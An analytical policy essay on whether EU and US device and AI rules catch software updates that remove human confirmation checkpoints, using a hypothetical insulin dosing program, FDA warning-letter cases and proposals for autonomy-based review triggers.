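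### Schnurr's four layers of change

In his June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are companies, regulators and universities, Schnurr suggests how the Commission could make the definition workable. The paper's series received support or input from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says that these companies aren't responsible for the contents and that the views are the author's own. Still, companies that constantly update software benefit if few updates need a new assessment. Schnurr recommends that routine changes normally stay outside the rule, though some of his other proposals would be less favourable to these companies.

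One is a typology of changes that may alter a system's risks. It has four layers:

- **The model**, for example training on different data or a new architecture.
- **The surrounding system**, for example access to external tools or new instructions to the model that unlock new abilities.
- **Safeguards**, for example filters, guardrails and safety thresholds.
- **Organisation and accountability**, including human oversight arrangements and transfers of control between provider and deployer.

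A provider that checked every release against these layers would have to consider human oversight each time, not only when a developer happened to mention it. The 20% threshold in update 2 could count as a safety threshold, and deleting the nurse's confirmation changes the oversight arrangements. The last layer also applies when a hospital stops assigning nurses to the screen, which the Act's own definition barely covers.

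But the typology only identifies changes that *may* be substantial, and Schnurr's criteria for deciding which ones are don't mention human oversight. He suggests that the Commission add lists of changes that do and don't qualify, using the software chart for medical devices as a model. Another model is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the cybersecurity of products that defines substantial changes in a very similar way. In draft guidance on that law, the Commission gave examples of updates that do and don't qualify, and considered whether an update makes a known risk more likely or more serious. It has since issued guidance for manufacturers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Equivalent guidance for the AI Act could include the question of whether a person sees fewer of the system's mistakes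 after an update.

Schnurr also proposes a periodic check on whether many small updates, none of them substantial alone, have together become a substantial modification. The check may be needed because a team that ships an update every two weeks will probably compare each one with the previous release, even though the definition refers to the initial assessment. A yearly comparison with the assessed version would show that the nurse, who once confirmed every dose, now confirms one in ten. Schnurr doesn't settle who would make the comparison or how often, and he says the benefit must be weighed against the extra work.

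The definition is least useful for general-purpose systems, which usually have no initial assessment to refer back to. Schnurr's example is a company that gives all its employees a chat assistant. Staff in the personnel department begin to use it to summarise CVs, and some then have it compare candidates. Nobody decided to use it for recruitment, which is a high-risk use. Suppose the assistant can also send rejection letters, but asks before sending them. An update that makes it send them without asking removes a human checkpoint, but no version with that checkpoint was ever assessed.

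Under Article 25, a company can become a provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. Schnurr thinks this rule is poorly suited to AI agents, because their purpose can emerge from their own behaviour instead of anyone's decision. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification might help a little. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That could lead to a first assessment of the assistant, which would give later updates a baseline. It wouldn't help with checkpoints the assistant had already lost, and the remedies proposed for such systems need a different starting point.

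### Medical AI and its two separate tests

The insulin program would fall under both the AI Act and the MDR. MDCG and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, explained how the two laws apply together in joint guidance in June 2025 (MDCG 2025-6). AI software that needs a notified body under the device rules is generally high-risk under the AI Act. The provider goes through one conformity assessment, in which the notified body also checks whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements.

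The two laws have separate tests for changes, and a provider has to apply both, which can give different results. Moving the insulin program to a new operating system is a significant change on the device software chart, but it may have no effect on human oversight or any other AI Act requirement (though recital 128 gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance). A maker might also have good evidence that a more accurate model outweighs the loss of the nurse's confirmation, and conclude that the device's benefit/risk ratio hasn't worsened. It would still have to explain under Article 14 how anyone could effectively oversee the new version.

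The European Parliament wanted to merge the AI requirements into medical device law. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and its position prevailed in the 2026 amendments, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The amendments removed only machinery from the main group of products that must meet the high-risk requirements, so medical devices remain in it.

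They also let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, and they require it to specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Article 14 is among the requirements it may limit. If the Commission decided that the device rules protect patients well enough without Article 14, removing a nurse's confirmation from those devices might no longer affect compliance with the AI Act.

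The Commission's pending proposal to revise the MDR would go further by moving medical devices to the group where the high-risk requirements don't apply by default, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Commission could bring particular requirements back through later legislation. Until it did, the insulin maker would have to consider only the device test, which doesn't require anyone to assess human oversight for its own sake.

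### Dates, older systems and the missing guidelines

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the loan program, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as the insulin program. Until then, a provider can remove a human checkpoint without any consequence under Article 43(4).

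For systems already on the market by those dates, the high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The grace period covers a whole type and model, so if one unit is sold in time, later units of the same design are covered too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the insulin maker deleted the nurse's confirmation in September 2028, the deletion could bring the program under the high-risk rules for the first time. If it did so in July 2028, it could keep selling the version without the confirmation, and the high-risk rules would not apply to that version until the next significant change. This gives a maker that expects to remove a confirmation eventually a reason to do so before the relevant date.

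Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That definition is hard to apply to older systems because it depends on what the provider foresaw in an initial conformity assessment, which these systems never had under the AI Act. The insulin program's device assessment could serve as a substitute, but the loan program may have no outside assessment.

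Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle several of these points, but it sets no deadline. The Commission lists them among its planned publications in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but doesn't appear to have issued them by early December 2026. It was also slow with the related guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the draft came out on 19 May 2026, after the Commission had missed a February deadline. Without the guidelines on substantial modification, providers now designing systems for 2027 and 2028 have to guess how much human oversight they can later remove before the Commission would call the change substantial.

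## Whether these tests catch a quietly removed checkpoint

The first of the five updates to the insulin program deletes the nurse's confirmation outright, and it is the only one that would probably lead to a new review under all the rules. Each of the other four either keeps part of the confirmation or keeps the confirmation rule but changes its effect in practice. Whether anyone outside the company reviews those four depends on what the company wrote down beforehand and how it estimates the risk.

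### The five updates under each set of rules

The verdicts below come from applying the published rules to an imaginary product. No regulator has ruled on any of these updates, and readers could reasonably disagree with several verdicts. "Caught" means a maker who applied the rules honestly would need a new review before releasing the update.

The table rests on four assumptions. The maker's risk file lists the nurse's and doctor's confirmations as risk controls. The PCCP covers only retraining of the model, with a limit of 4% wrong doses. In Europe, the program is an older device to which MDCG's list applies. The fourth assumption is that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply, although they will not cover medical devices until August 2028.

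| Update | 510(k) test | PCCP for retraining | EU device list | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nurse's confirmation deleted | Caught | Caught | Caught | Probably caught |
| 2. Nurse confirms only changes above 20% | Probably caught | Probably caught | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3. Dose goes ahead after 60 seconds | Probably caught | Probably caught | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4. Auto-confirm on by default | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
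| 5. New model calls the doctor less often | Probably caught | Missed | Probably caught | Unclear |

The first four verdicts for the PCCP are the same as for the 510(k) test. The plan doesn't mention those updates, so the maker has to go back to the 510(k) questions. The plan does cover update 5 and tests only the new model's accuracy, so the maker can release that update without another submission.

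The FDA's software flowchart leaves some doubt about update 1, because it covers new and modified risk controls but doesn't mention removed ones. Recent enforcement removes most of that doubt. In *Nikkiso Medical America, Inc* (2021), a warning letter to a maker of dialysis machines, the FDA objected to a function that changed the rate of fluid removal automatically, "with no clinician involvement". The public summary of an earlier 510(k) had described a monitor whose readings a healthcare provider could use to change the rate. The FDA said the automatic function was a change that could significantly affect safety. It also identified a new risk that clinicians would rely on the automation and therefore monitor and adjust the treatment less. If the loss of a clinician's attention is a new risk, the insulin maker can't argue that the cleared device already controlled it.

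A second letter, the FDA's *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC* (2026), concerned software that monitors hospital patients for dangerous heart rhythms. The company had added a function for silencing alarms and decided that this didn't change the control mechanism, the subject of question B2 in the FDA's general guidance. The FDA disagreed, because the function changed how the user controls the device and could lead staff to miss a life-threatening condition. On this broad reading, B2 should also cover a pump that no longer waits for a nurse.

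The general guidance's exclusion of software changes seems to give makers little protection in practice. The FDA didn't have to address the exclusion in Nihon Kohden's case, because the company had used question B2 in its own assessment. But in *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a letter to the maker of a wearable heart monitor, the FDA also applied question B5 of the general guidance to an adjusted algorithm.

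Updates 2 and 3 resemble the FDA's example of a surgical robot that needs a new 510(k) because its tolerance was widened. The control still exists, but it lets more through. Update 3 also reverses what happens when the nurse doesn't answer, so the control is a different one even if the screen looks almost the same.

Both updates are hard to classify using the EU device list because the algorithm replaces the nurse only some of the time. If the closed-loop question doesn't apply, the maker has to judge whether the benefit/risk ratio has worsened, and that judgment depends on whether the maker has measured how many errors nurses catch. For a device certified under the newer MDR, the answer would depend on its risk class and often on the contract with its notified body.

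The verdicts under the AI Act are mostly "unclear" because nobody has settled what it means for a change to "affect" compliance. Deleting the nurse's confirmation makes the program much more autonomous, and a notified body would struggle to accept that the original assessment still covers it. After updates 2 and 3, the maker can point to the remaining confirmations, the screen and the stop button.

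Update 4 is the hardest to judge under any of the rules, since the regulator has already seen the auto-confirm setting. The FDA objected to Nihon Kohden's update because it let users enable a silencing function that the cleared device didn't have. By the same reasoning, adding an auto-confirm setting would need a new 510(k), but it is less clear that changing the default of an existing one would. One reason to review the change is that the cleared program waits for a nurse unless the hospital turns auto-confirm on, while the updated program waits only if the hospital turns it off. However, any hospital could already have used the setting on every ward. A reviewer would want to know what the maker originally told the regulator about how many hospitals would turn it on.

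Update 5 would probably get a fresh review under the 510(k) test and the EU device list because the maker has replaced the dosing algorithm, not because the doctor sees fewer cases. The reviewers might check only the accuracy of the doses and never ask about referrals. Under the AI Act, the technical file could still truthfully state that a doctor must agree whenever the model is unsure. In Schnurr's similar hospital example, the vendor had already declared its recalibration in a change plan. He concludes that the update, judged on its own, probably isn't a substantial modification.

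### Confirmations that nobody recorded as a risk control

These verdicts would be worse if the maker had kept poor records. Suppose the insulin maker's files had listed the confirmation screen as a "workflow feature" or a way to keep an audit trail. Question 3b in the software flowchart concerns risk controls, and the FDA leaves manufacturers to identify hazards and their causes in their own risk files. An employee could then sincerely answer that update 1 changes no risk control. This mistake is easy to make if a check works partly through habits the company doesn't know about, such as nurses glancing at the patient's meal tray before they press the button.

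Rules about what users do are more useful here than rules about risk controls. The FDA's general guidance covers changes in workflow whether or not the maker regards a step as a safeguard, and MDCG's question about required user input doesn't mention safeguards. The AI Act requires the provider to assess and describe human oversight before selling the system, so a file that left out the nurse would be defective from the start. If the system is a medical device, a notified body might notice the omission. Under the 510(k) rules, the only outsider who would normally see the decision is an FDA inspector reading the file, and the inspector would have to notice that something was missing.

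The maker of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, weakened a check for convenience. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured.

In the original design, operators set the treatment values by hand and then typed them in at a console, and the computer allowed treatment only if the two sets matched. According to *The Operator Interface*, an account of how staff used the machine, operators complained that this took too long. The manufacturer then let them copy the data by pressing the return key, so a quick series of key presses completed the form. According to the account, this change "was to figure in several accidents".

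The shortcut weakened the comparison because a copied value always matches the original. If an operator set a value wrongly by hand and then pressed return without looking, the computer would still display "verified". The shortcut also made data entry much faster, which was dangerous because a programming fault could make the machine miss a correction if the operator finished within about eight seconds. In two accidents at a hospital in Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, went back and corrected the letter, and pressed return through the remaining fields. The machine missed the correction and fired the beam with the wrong settings.

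The return key therefore contributed to the Texas accidents, but only in combination with the programming fault, and a different fault caused at least one of the other accidents. Operators had also learned to ignore warnings. The machine could stop with an obscure error message up to 40 times a day, usually without consequences, and operators could continue by pressing a single key.

The manufacturer introduced the shortcut before it installed the first machine, so no rule about updates would have applied. But a similar update to a modern device could easily escape review. The operator would still have to press a key for every value, so a maker could argue that the "required user input" is still there. The FDA's question 3b would apply if the maker had recorded double entry as a control against wrong settings. If the maker had recorded it only as the way operators fill in the form, the update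 would look like a sensible response to complaints about typing.

### Settings, defaults and the model's behaviour

An update can also weaken a checkpoint by changing a number that doesn't appear on any screen, such as a threshold in a configuration file or the confidence level at which a model asks for help. A reviewer who compared the two versions' menus and instructions would find no difference. Comparing the new version with the last assessed one helps only if it covers how many cases, and how many of the mistakes, reach a person.

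Of the existing tests, the AI Act's is the best suited to catching a quietly removed checkpoint, at least on a broad reading, because a change to any part of the system can affect compliance with the oversight requirement. But a provider may be able to rely on the exemption for foreseen changes if it had the setting assessed or described future retraining. Under the 510(k) rules, the maker could document a new default in its files without telling anyone outside the company. Hospitals might learn of the change if the maker includes it in the release notes.

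iRhythm's heart monitor, the Zio AT, gives a real example of a number that determined how much people saw. The patch records a patient's heart rhythm and transmits irregular events for review. It could transmit only 100 events that the patient had triggered and 500 that it had detected automatically, and then it stopped. The FDA found that the instructions told neither doctors nor patients about this limit. A small alert appeared on the doctor's report, but the instructions didn't explain what it meant.

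iRhythm had received complaints about the limit since at least 2019. They revealed two deaths, as well as significant irregular rhythms that nobody had reported to physicians. The FDA found them in the company's records during an inspection in the summer of 2022. The patch gives no treatment, so the people reviewing its recordings weren't a checkpoint in the strict sense, and the FDA treated the limit as a failure of labelling and complaint handling instead of an unsubmitted change. The limit was also part of the design, and the FDA's letter doesn't suggest that an update had lowered it. Still, an update that did lower it would have cut down human review without changing how well the patch detected anything.

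### Removal as a return to the specification

Question 2 of the software flowchart exempts changes that only restore the cleared specification. This is reasonable for bug fixes, but it could also exempt the removal of a human step that the specification never required. If the specification stated only that the program "sends the dose to the pump", the maker could describe the nurse's confirmation as an extra that it had added later and was now removing.

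One of the FDA's examples shows how a human step can disappear this way. An archive for medical images is supposed to fetch a patient's earlier scans automatically, but a software error forces users to open them by hand. Correcting the error makes the manual step unnecessary, and the FDA accepts that the manufacturer can simply document the change. Opening an old scan isn't a safeguard, so nothing is lost. But a bug could also force nurses to approve doses that the specification let through automatically, and they might catch mistakes while doing so.

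The FDA wants manufacturers to analyse the overall effect of such a fix on risk and performance. It considers this especially important for features that were in the cleared specification but that the manufacturer hadn't yet built. Suppose a company got a specification with an "automatic mode" cleared, but first sold the program without that mode. It couldn't assume that it may switch the mode on later. However, the company would do the analysis itself and keep it in its own files.

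Nikkiso's dispute with the FDA was about what the baseline contained. The company argued that the FDA had cleared the automatic function because validation testing in an appendix to its first 510(k) had covered it. The FDA replied that neither of the machine's two 510(k)s had adequately described the function. It noted that the summaries and the statements of what the machine was for didn't mention it, and it quoted the sentence about the healthcare provider adjusting the rate. That sentence documented the provider's role, as a clear description would document the nurse's role in the insulin program.

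This is the closest real case to update 1, but it may not have involved an update. The FDA wrote of the "introduction" of the automatic function, while Nikkiso said the function had been there from the beginning. The FDA first wrote to the company about the issue in August 2019 and sent the formal warning in May 2021. It closed the case in July 2025 because the company appeared to have addressed the violations (FDA, *Nikkiso Co, Ltd*, 2025).

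### Small steps and an outdated baseline

The FDA deals with a series of small relaxations by comparing the current device with the last cleared one, however old that is. *ICU Medical* (2025), an FDA warning letter about two infusion pump models, concerned multiple changes made since clearances in 2011 and 2013. The FDA also told a foreign manufacturer in 2025 to assess the cumulative effect of its changes, RAPS (2025) reported. The AI Act's definition also refers back to the first conformity assessment, but Schnurr's periodic check on accumulated updates is only a proposal.

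But these rules work only if somebody keeps a running total of the changes, and the people who remember that nurses once confirmed every dose may have left the company. Unless one of the changes leads to a submission, nobody outside the company has to see the total.

The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX failed to keep up with the aircraft's design. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing changed the size and position of the engines and added a flight-control function called MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

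Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had certified the system. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing hadn't updated the technical description of MCAS to reflect the changes, that it hadn't consistently updated its safety assessments, and that no one had identified how the changes might add to the pilots' workload.

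Michael Stumo, a critic of Boeing whose daughter died in the second crash, told the US Senate that the company had drastically strengthened MCAS in 2016 and never informed the FAA (Stumo, 2020). Stumo was not an investigator, and the US transportation department's inspector general was more cautious. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general concluded that the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so a skipped step does not fully explain the misunderstanding.

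Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it went wrong, although they weren't a checkpoint in the sense used here because MCAS acted without their approval. The NTSB (2019), the US transport accident investigator, found that the FAA's guidance relied on inadequate assumptions about how pilots would respond to failures such as unintended MCAS activation. Its report focused particularly on the effect of several alerts at once.

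The MCAS case shows that an automatic function can become more powerful while the people who are supposed to correct it keep the same tasks. Boeing made that change before the FAA certified the aircraft, though, not in an update after approval. The insulin maker could make a similar change by raising the largest dose the pump accepts. The nurse would confirm doses as before, but each mistake she missed could do more harm, and a risk assessment that assumed the old limit would be out of date.

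### When the customer stops confirming

A hospital can remove a checkpoint without an update from the manufacturer. It might turn on auto-confirm everywhere, give one nurse forty screens, or tell staff to approve doses in batches at the end of a round. Neither the FDA's 510(k) test nor MDCG's list fits these decisions, because both concern changes a manufacturer makes to its device.

Of the four, only the AI Act places duties on the customer. But a hospital that fails to confirm breaks those duties without modifying the software, so no new assessment follows, and an authority could act only after it found out about the breach.

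The maker may be best placed to notice that a checkpoint has stopped working, if the program sends back usage data. If nurses on one ward confirm every dose within half a second, or a single account confirms doses day and night for a week, the checkpoint has probably stopped working there. None of these tests for changes requires the maker to look for such patterns. The maker might even use them to justify removing the confirmation in its next update, since a step that everyone clicks through looks unnecessary.

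### How the FDA found unsubmitted changes

In all these situations, the maker or the customer decides first, so a removal may stay hidden until an outsider has a reason to look. Several recent American cases provide examples of such reasons.

The FDA cleared Nihon Kohden's monitoring software in July 2022. Less than three months later, the company added the silencing function after concluding that the change needed only a note in its files. The FDA discovered the function during an inspection on 23 and 24 February 2026, so hospitals could have used it for more than three years before an investigator read that note. The FDA's letter doesn't mention any injury.

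In April 2023, ICU Medical assessed a software update for one of its infusion pumps. It recorded that the update involved new or significantly modified risks and changed a risk control for a hazard that could cause significant harm. The company's written procedure called for a new 510(k) submission in that situation, but the company only documented the change. The FDA found the assessment during an inspection in July and August 2024.

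The update was part of ICU Medical's response to a recall in the FDA's most serious class, so it was probably an attempt to make the pump safer. The company had also stated in the labelling that the FDA hadn't reviewed the software, but the FDA replied that this wasn't sufficient. By the same reasoning, the insulin maker couldn't avoid a required submission by telling hospitals that its program no longer waits for a nurse.

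The inspection at iRhythm revealed that the company had changed the device without new submissions, and much of the detail came from documents the company sent in reply. One described an algorithm that it had adjusted in September 2019, almost three years before the inspection. The FDA mentioned further changes that it still couldn't judge because the company had given too little information.

An inspection of one company can also implicate another. The law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) describes how the FDA used findings from its inspection of a company called React to accuse a second company, BMC, of significantly modifying its devices without new clearances. The FDA doesn't appear to have inspected BMC separately.

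The FDA based its warning to Nikkiso on a brochure and a website that advertised "automatic changes of fluid removal," without relying on an inspection. Makers that automate a human task often have a commercial reason to advertise it, so regulators can easily look for removed checkpoints in marketing material. This wouldn't work for a changed default or a model that asks for help less often, since few companies would advertise either.

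Sometimes the maker finds the problem first. RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo* (2025), a copy of an FDA recall record, reports that internal testing of another infusion pump revealed a sequence of steps that could bypass the alert for the maximum dose. The recall covered 1,701 pumps. The record doesn't establish whether an update created the gap or it had always been there.

In the Nihon Kohden and ICU Medical cases, the FDA could base its argument on the company's own written analysis. It disagreed with one of Nihon Kohden's answers and held ICU Medical to that company's own procedure. If a company had never thought of the nurse's confirmation as a safeguard, it would have no written answer about it for the FDA to dispute. Inspectors are therefore more likely to find a removal that the company considered and misjudged than one it overlooked.

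### How common are such removals?

Nobody knows how often makers quietly remove human checkpoints, and the known cases are a poor guide. Innolitics' *A note too far* (2026) provides the best available count of FDA enforcement. The consultancy used AI to classify all 3,621 entries in the FDA's online database of warning letters and found 64 in which the FDA objected that a company had changed an already authorised device, or expanded its claims, without a new submission. Fourteen of these letters involved software. In 11, the company had changed code or firmware, and in the other 3 it had only made broader claims about what the software could do.

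Judging by Innolitics' descriptions, only one of the 14 letters, Nikkiso's, concerns software that took over a decision from a clinician. None of the 64 concerns retraining an AI model. This could mean that makers of AI devices are careful, but Innolitics suggests it could also reflect how new most of these devices are and how long inspections take.

Innolitics is more confident that the arrangement works than its comparison justifies. It compares the 64 letters, which cover about five and a half years, with the "tens of thousands" of changes that it believes manufacturers document each year without a new submission. It gives no source for the larger number, and it acknowledges that the FDA settles some disagreements without a public letter and never sees many changes at all. The 64 letters would represent 640 wrong decisions if one in ten led to a warning letter, or 6,400 if one in a hundred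 did.

The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Software was involved in 7 of the 40 letters from 2021 to 2024 and in 7 of the 24 since January 2025. Companies may be making more mistakes with software, or the FDA may be paying more attention to it. The numbers are also small enough that the higher share could be due to chance.

Therac-25 and the 737 MAX are even weaker evidence about frequency, because people investigated them in such detail only after patients and passengers had died. Nobody investigates a removed checkpoint that hurts no one, or one that causes harm doctors attribute to the patient's illness. Doctors could easily make that mistake with an occasional wrong insulin dose in a hospital full of very sick people.

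The FDA could get a much better estimate by drawing a random sample of the changes that manufacturers have documented without a submission and checking whether each change leaves a person confirming less than in the cleared version. If it examined 300 changes and found none that did, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the changes documented this way do. The sample would still miss changes that manufacturers never documented and checkpoints that hospitals had abandoned on their own.

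## The case for making removal of a checkpoint a trigger in itself

Updates often escape review because the maker first has to judge how much a person's confirmation mattered. A simpler rule would avoid that judgement. Someone outside the company would have to review any update that lets something happen without a confirmation the assessed version required, however accurate the software is.

The main argument for this rule is that the regulator approved a person and a machine working together. In the insulin example, it accepted a program and a nurse who together let wrong doses through 1.6% of the time, not a program that does so 4% of the time by itself.

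The maker may well have tested the model on its own and shown the regulator the results, so people who make this argument can overstate it when they call the new version untested, as they sometimes do. But the regulator judged those results good enough for a program that advises a nurse, and has not judged whether they are good enough for one that controls a pump by itself. The maker may be right that they are good enough for both, and the rule would only prevent it from deciding this alone.

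### Approving the system instead of the product

In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argue that the FDA and similar agencies should stop treating medical AI only as a product. Patient outcomes also depend on how doctors react to the output, how many staff a hospital has and what insurers pay for. They want regulators to evaluate all of this together, which they call the "system approach".

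A useful example is a hypothetical update described by the FDA. A program monitors a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and oxygen level, and warns the doctor when the patient is becoming unstable. After retraining, its sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged, but it can now give its warning 15 minutes in advance. Doctors may start to ignore the alarm if they see nothing wrong with the patient when it sounds, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

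Gerke and colleagues also describe how a checkpoint could weaken without any update. A regulator might approve a program on the understanding that a physician can always overrule it. If an insurer then pays only for what the program recommends, physicians will rarely overrule it, though they still have the right to. They ask whether regulators should consider this during approval but don't answer the question.

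They don't propose a rule about removing checkpoints. In its full form, their approach might require a separate authorisation for each hospital, based partly on the hospital's staffing and training and open to re-evaluation. They think this is out of reach for today's regulators and perhaps not desirable. As first steps, they suggest fuller studies of how doctors and nurses react to a program, training for users, continued monitoring, and tests of variants that give users more or less discretion. A maker that had tested the insulin program with and without the nurse's confirmation would already know roughly how much difference the confirmation made.

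They also observe that people make a system harder to predict, so a more autonomous program can be easier to assess. If no humans were involved at all, a regulator could approve an update by retesting it on a reference set of patients. But the regulator would still need to compare the machine alone with the machine and the nurse together, at least once. That comparison is difficult and later updates would be easier to check, which seems to me a reason to review the removal itself carefully.

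### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) studies AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

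"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 4, the agent involves the approver only when it can't get past an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, the observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

A reason for a separate trigger is that an update can raise an agent's autonomy without changing its score on any capability test. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), developers can only increase autonomy by making outside direction or oversight weaker or less frequent. The paper also notes that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes competing scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role, so an update could change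 an agent's level on one scale but not on another.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. The developer would submit evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher to an outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. That body would run its own private tests on the agent before issuing the certificate. If the specifications or the environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though minor updates could follow a faster procedure.

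The certification scheme doesn't single out the removal of an approval step. But an update that changed the user's role from approver to observer would take the agent above its certified maximum, so the developer would need a new certificate. Smaller removals could go unnoticed, because an agent that asks about every payment above $100 and one that asks only above $10,000 could both be at level 4.

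The paper's proposed method for measuring autonomy may be more useful here than its levels. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without user help, then allow increasing involvement until it succeeds often enough. A regulator could adapt the first round into a test for checkpoints by running the old and new versions on the same cases, with nobody answering, and listing the actions each takes. Any action that appears only on the new version's list used to wait for a person.

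### Rules for general-purpose models and agents

Several recent instruments outside device law call for a new assessment after a change. One chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers providers of the models that pose the largest risks to society. Providers who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". This can happen when the model gains access to additional tools or when its integration into AI systems changes materially. A provider that deliberately makes such a change must complete a full risk assessment before release.

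The Code doesn't mention removing human approval as a ground for an update, but an appendix lists "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" among the possible sources of risk. A provider that stopped its model from asking for approval could therefore need to update its report, but only if the change materially undermined its case on risks as large as a major cyberattack or loss of control over the model. An office assistant that began sending rejection letters without asking would hardly qualify. The provider also does the assessment itself, sometimes with outside evaluators. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Code is optional. Providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

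California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define this phrase. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their safety frameworks how they determine when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so these companies largely decide which modifications they have to report.

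Human oversight appears in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model, acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime such as theft if a human did it, and thereby contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. So California treats missing oversight as part of what makes a model dangerous, but doesn't require a company that removes oversight to report the removal as such. A company that deletes an approval prompt from the software around the model may not have modified the model at all.

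A federal bill from July 2026 uses almost the same trigger. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes an additional annual independent audit, which would check compliance but wouldn't have to happen before a particular update.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, comes closest to naming the removal of a checkpoint as a trigger for review. It recommends that organisations deploying agents require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and it sorts later changes by risk. "Minor changes such as prompt refinements" may get a lighter review, while "model updates or autonomy adjustments" may require a full governance review. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

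An "autonomy adjustment" should cover any update that lets an agent act without asking. But the rule "ask before deleting a file" may be a single sentence in the agent's prompt, its written instructions, so a developer who deletes that sentence both refines a prompt and adjusts the agent's autonomy. IMDA explains elsewhere that autonomy depends mainly on an agent's instructions and on human involvement, so the stricter category, autonomy adjustment, fits better. A busy developer could still easily classify the change as a prompt refinement, and organisations review their own changes, with no outside assessor.

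### A rule with three levels of response

A workable trigger needs a definition that people can apply without estimating risk. An update could count as a removal if, compared with the last version assessed from outside, at least one of these is true:

- An action goes ahead that used to wait for a person's answer.
- One answer releases more actions than before.
- The person has less time, or fewer options, for stopping or changing an action.

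The test in which nobody answers would catch most cases of the first kind. It would catch updates 1 to 3 to the insulin program, and update 4 if the testers used the default settings. For update 5, the nurse would confirm every dose and only the doctor would stay silent. The old model would hold back 200 doses per thousand and the new one 50, so 150 more would go ahead. The reviewer would then have to check whether the new model's greater certainty is justified. Since retraining always shifts such numbers a little, the rule would need a tolerance, perhaps two percentage points, measured from the assessed version so that small drops couldn't add up.

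The second condition covers batch approval, which matters for agents too. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, one of the cases IMDA describes, a user's approval of file edits lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. If an update made approval of edits permanent as well, users would still see a prompt, but only once per project.

The definition leaves out changes to what the person sees, such as hiding an uncertainty score. These changes can badly weaken a checkpoint, but almost every new screen involves one, and a trigger that covered them all would send far too many updates to review. They are better left to the existing tests of risk.

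The maker should report any checkpoint that its updates remove, including by changing a default. This applies even if its product is built on another company's model, because that company usually doesn't know which confirmations depend on the model. A hospital or bank should report when it drops a confirmation that the maker's instructions require. Software without a regulator would first need a body to receive the reports and keep a baseline, and one that issued autonomy certificates could do both.

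The response could depend on how much harm an unconfirmed mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it in time:

| Possible harm from an unconfirmed mistake | Response | When the maker may release |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | Notice to the assessor and to customers | Immediately |
| Serious but reversible in time, or minor but permanent | Short review of the maker's test results | After 30 days, unless the assessor objects |
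| Serious and impossible to undo in time | Full review | After approval |

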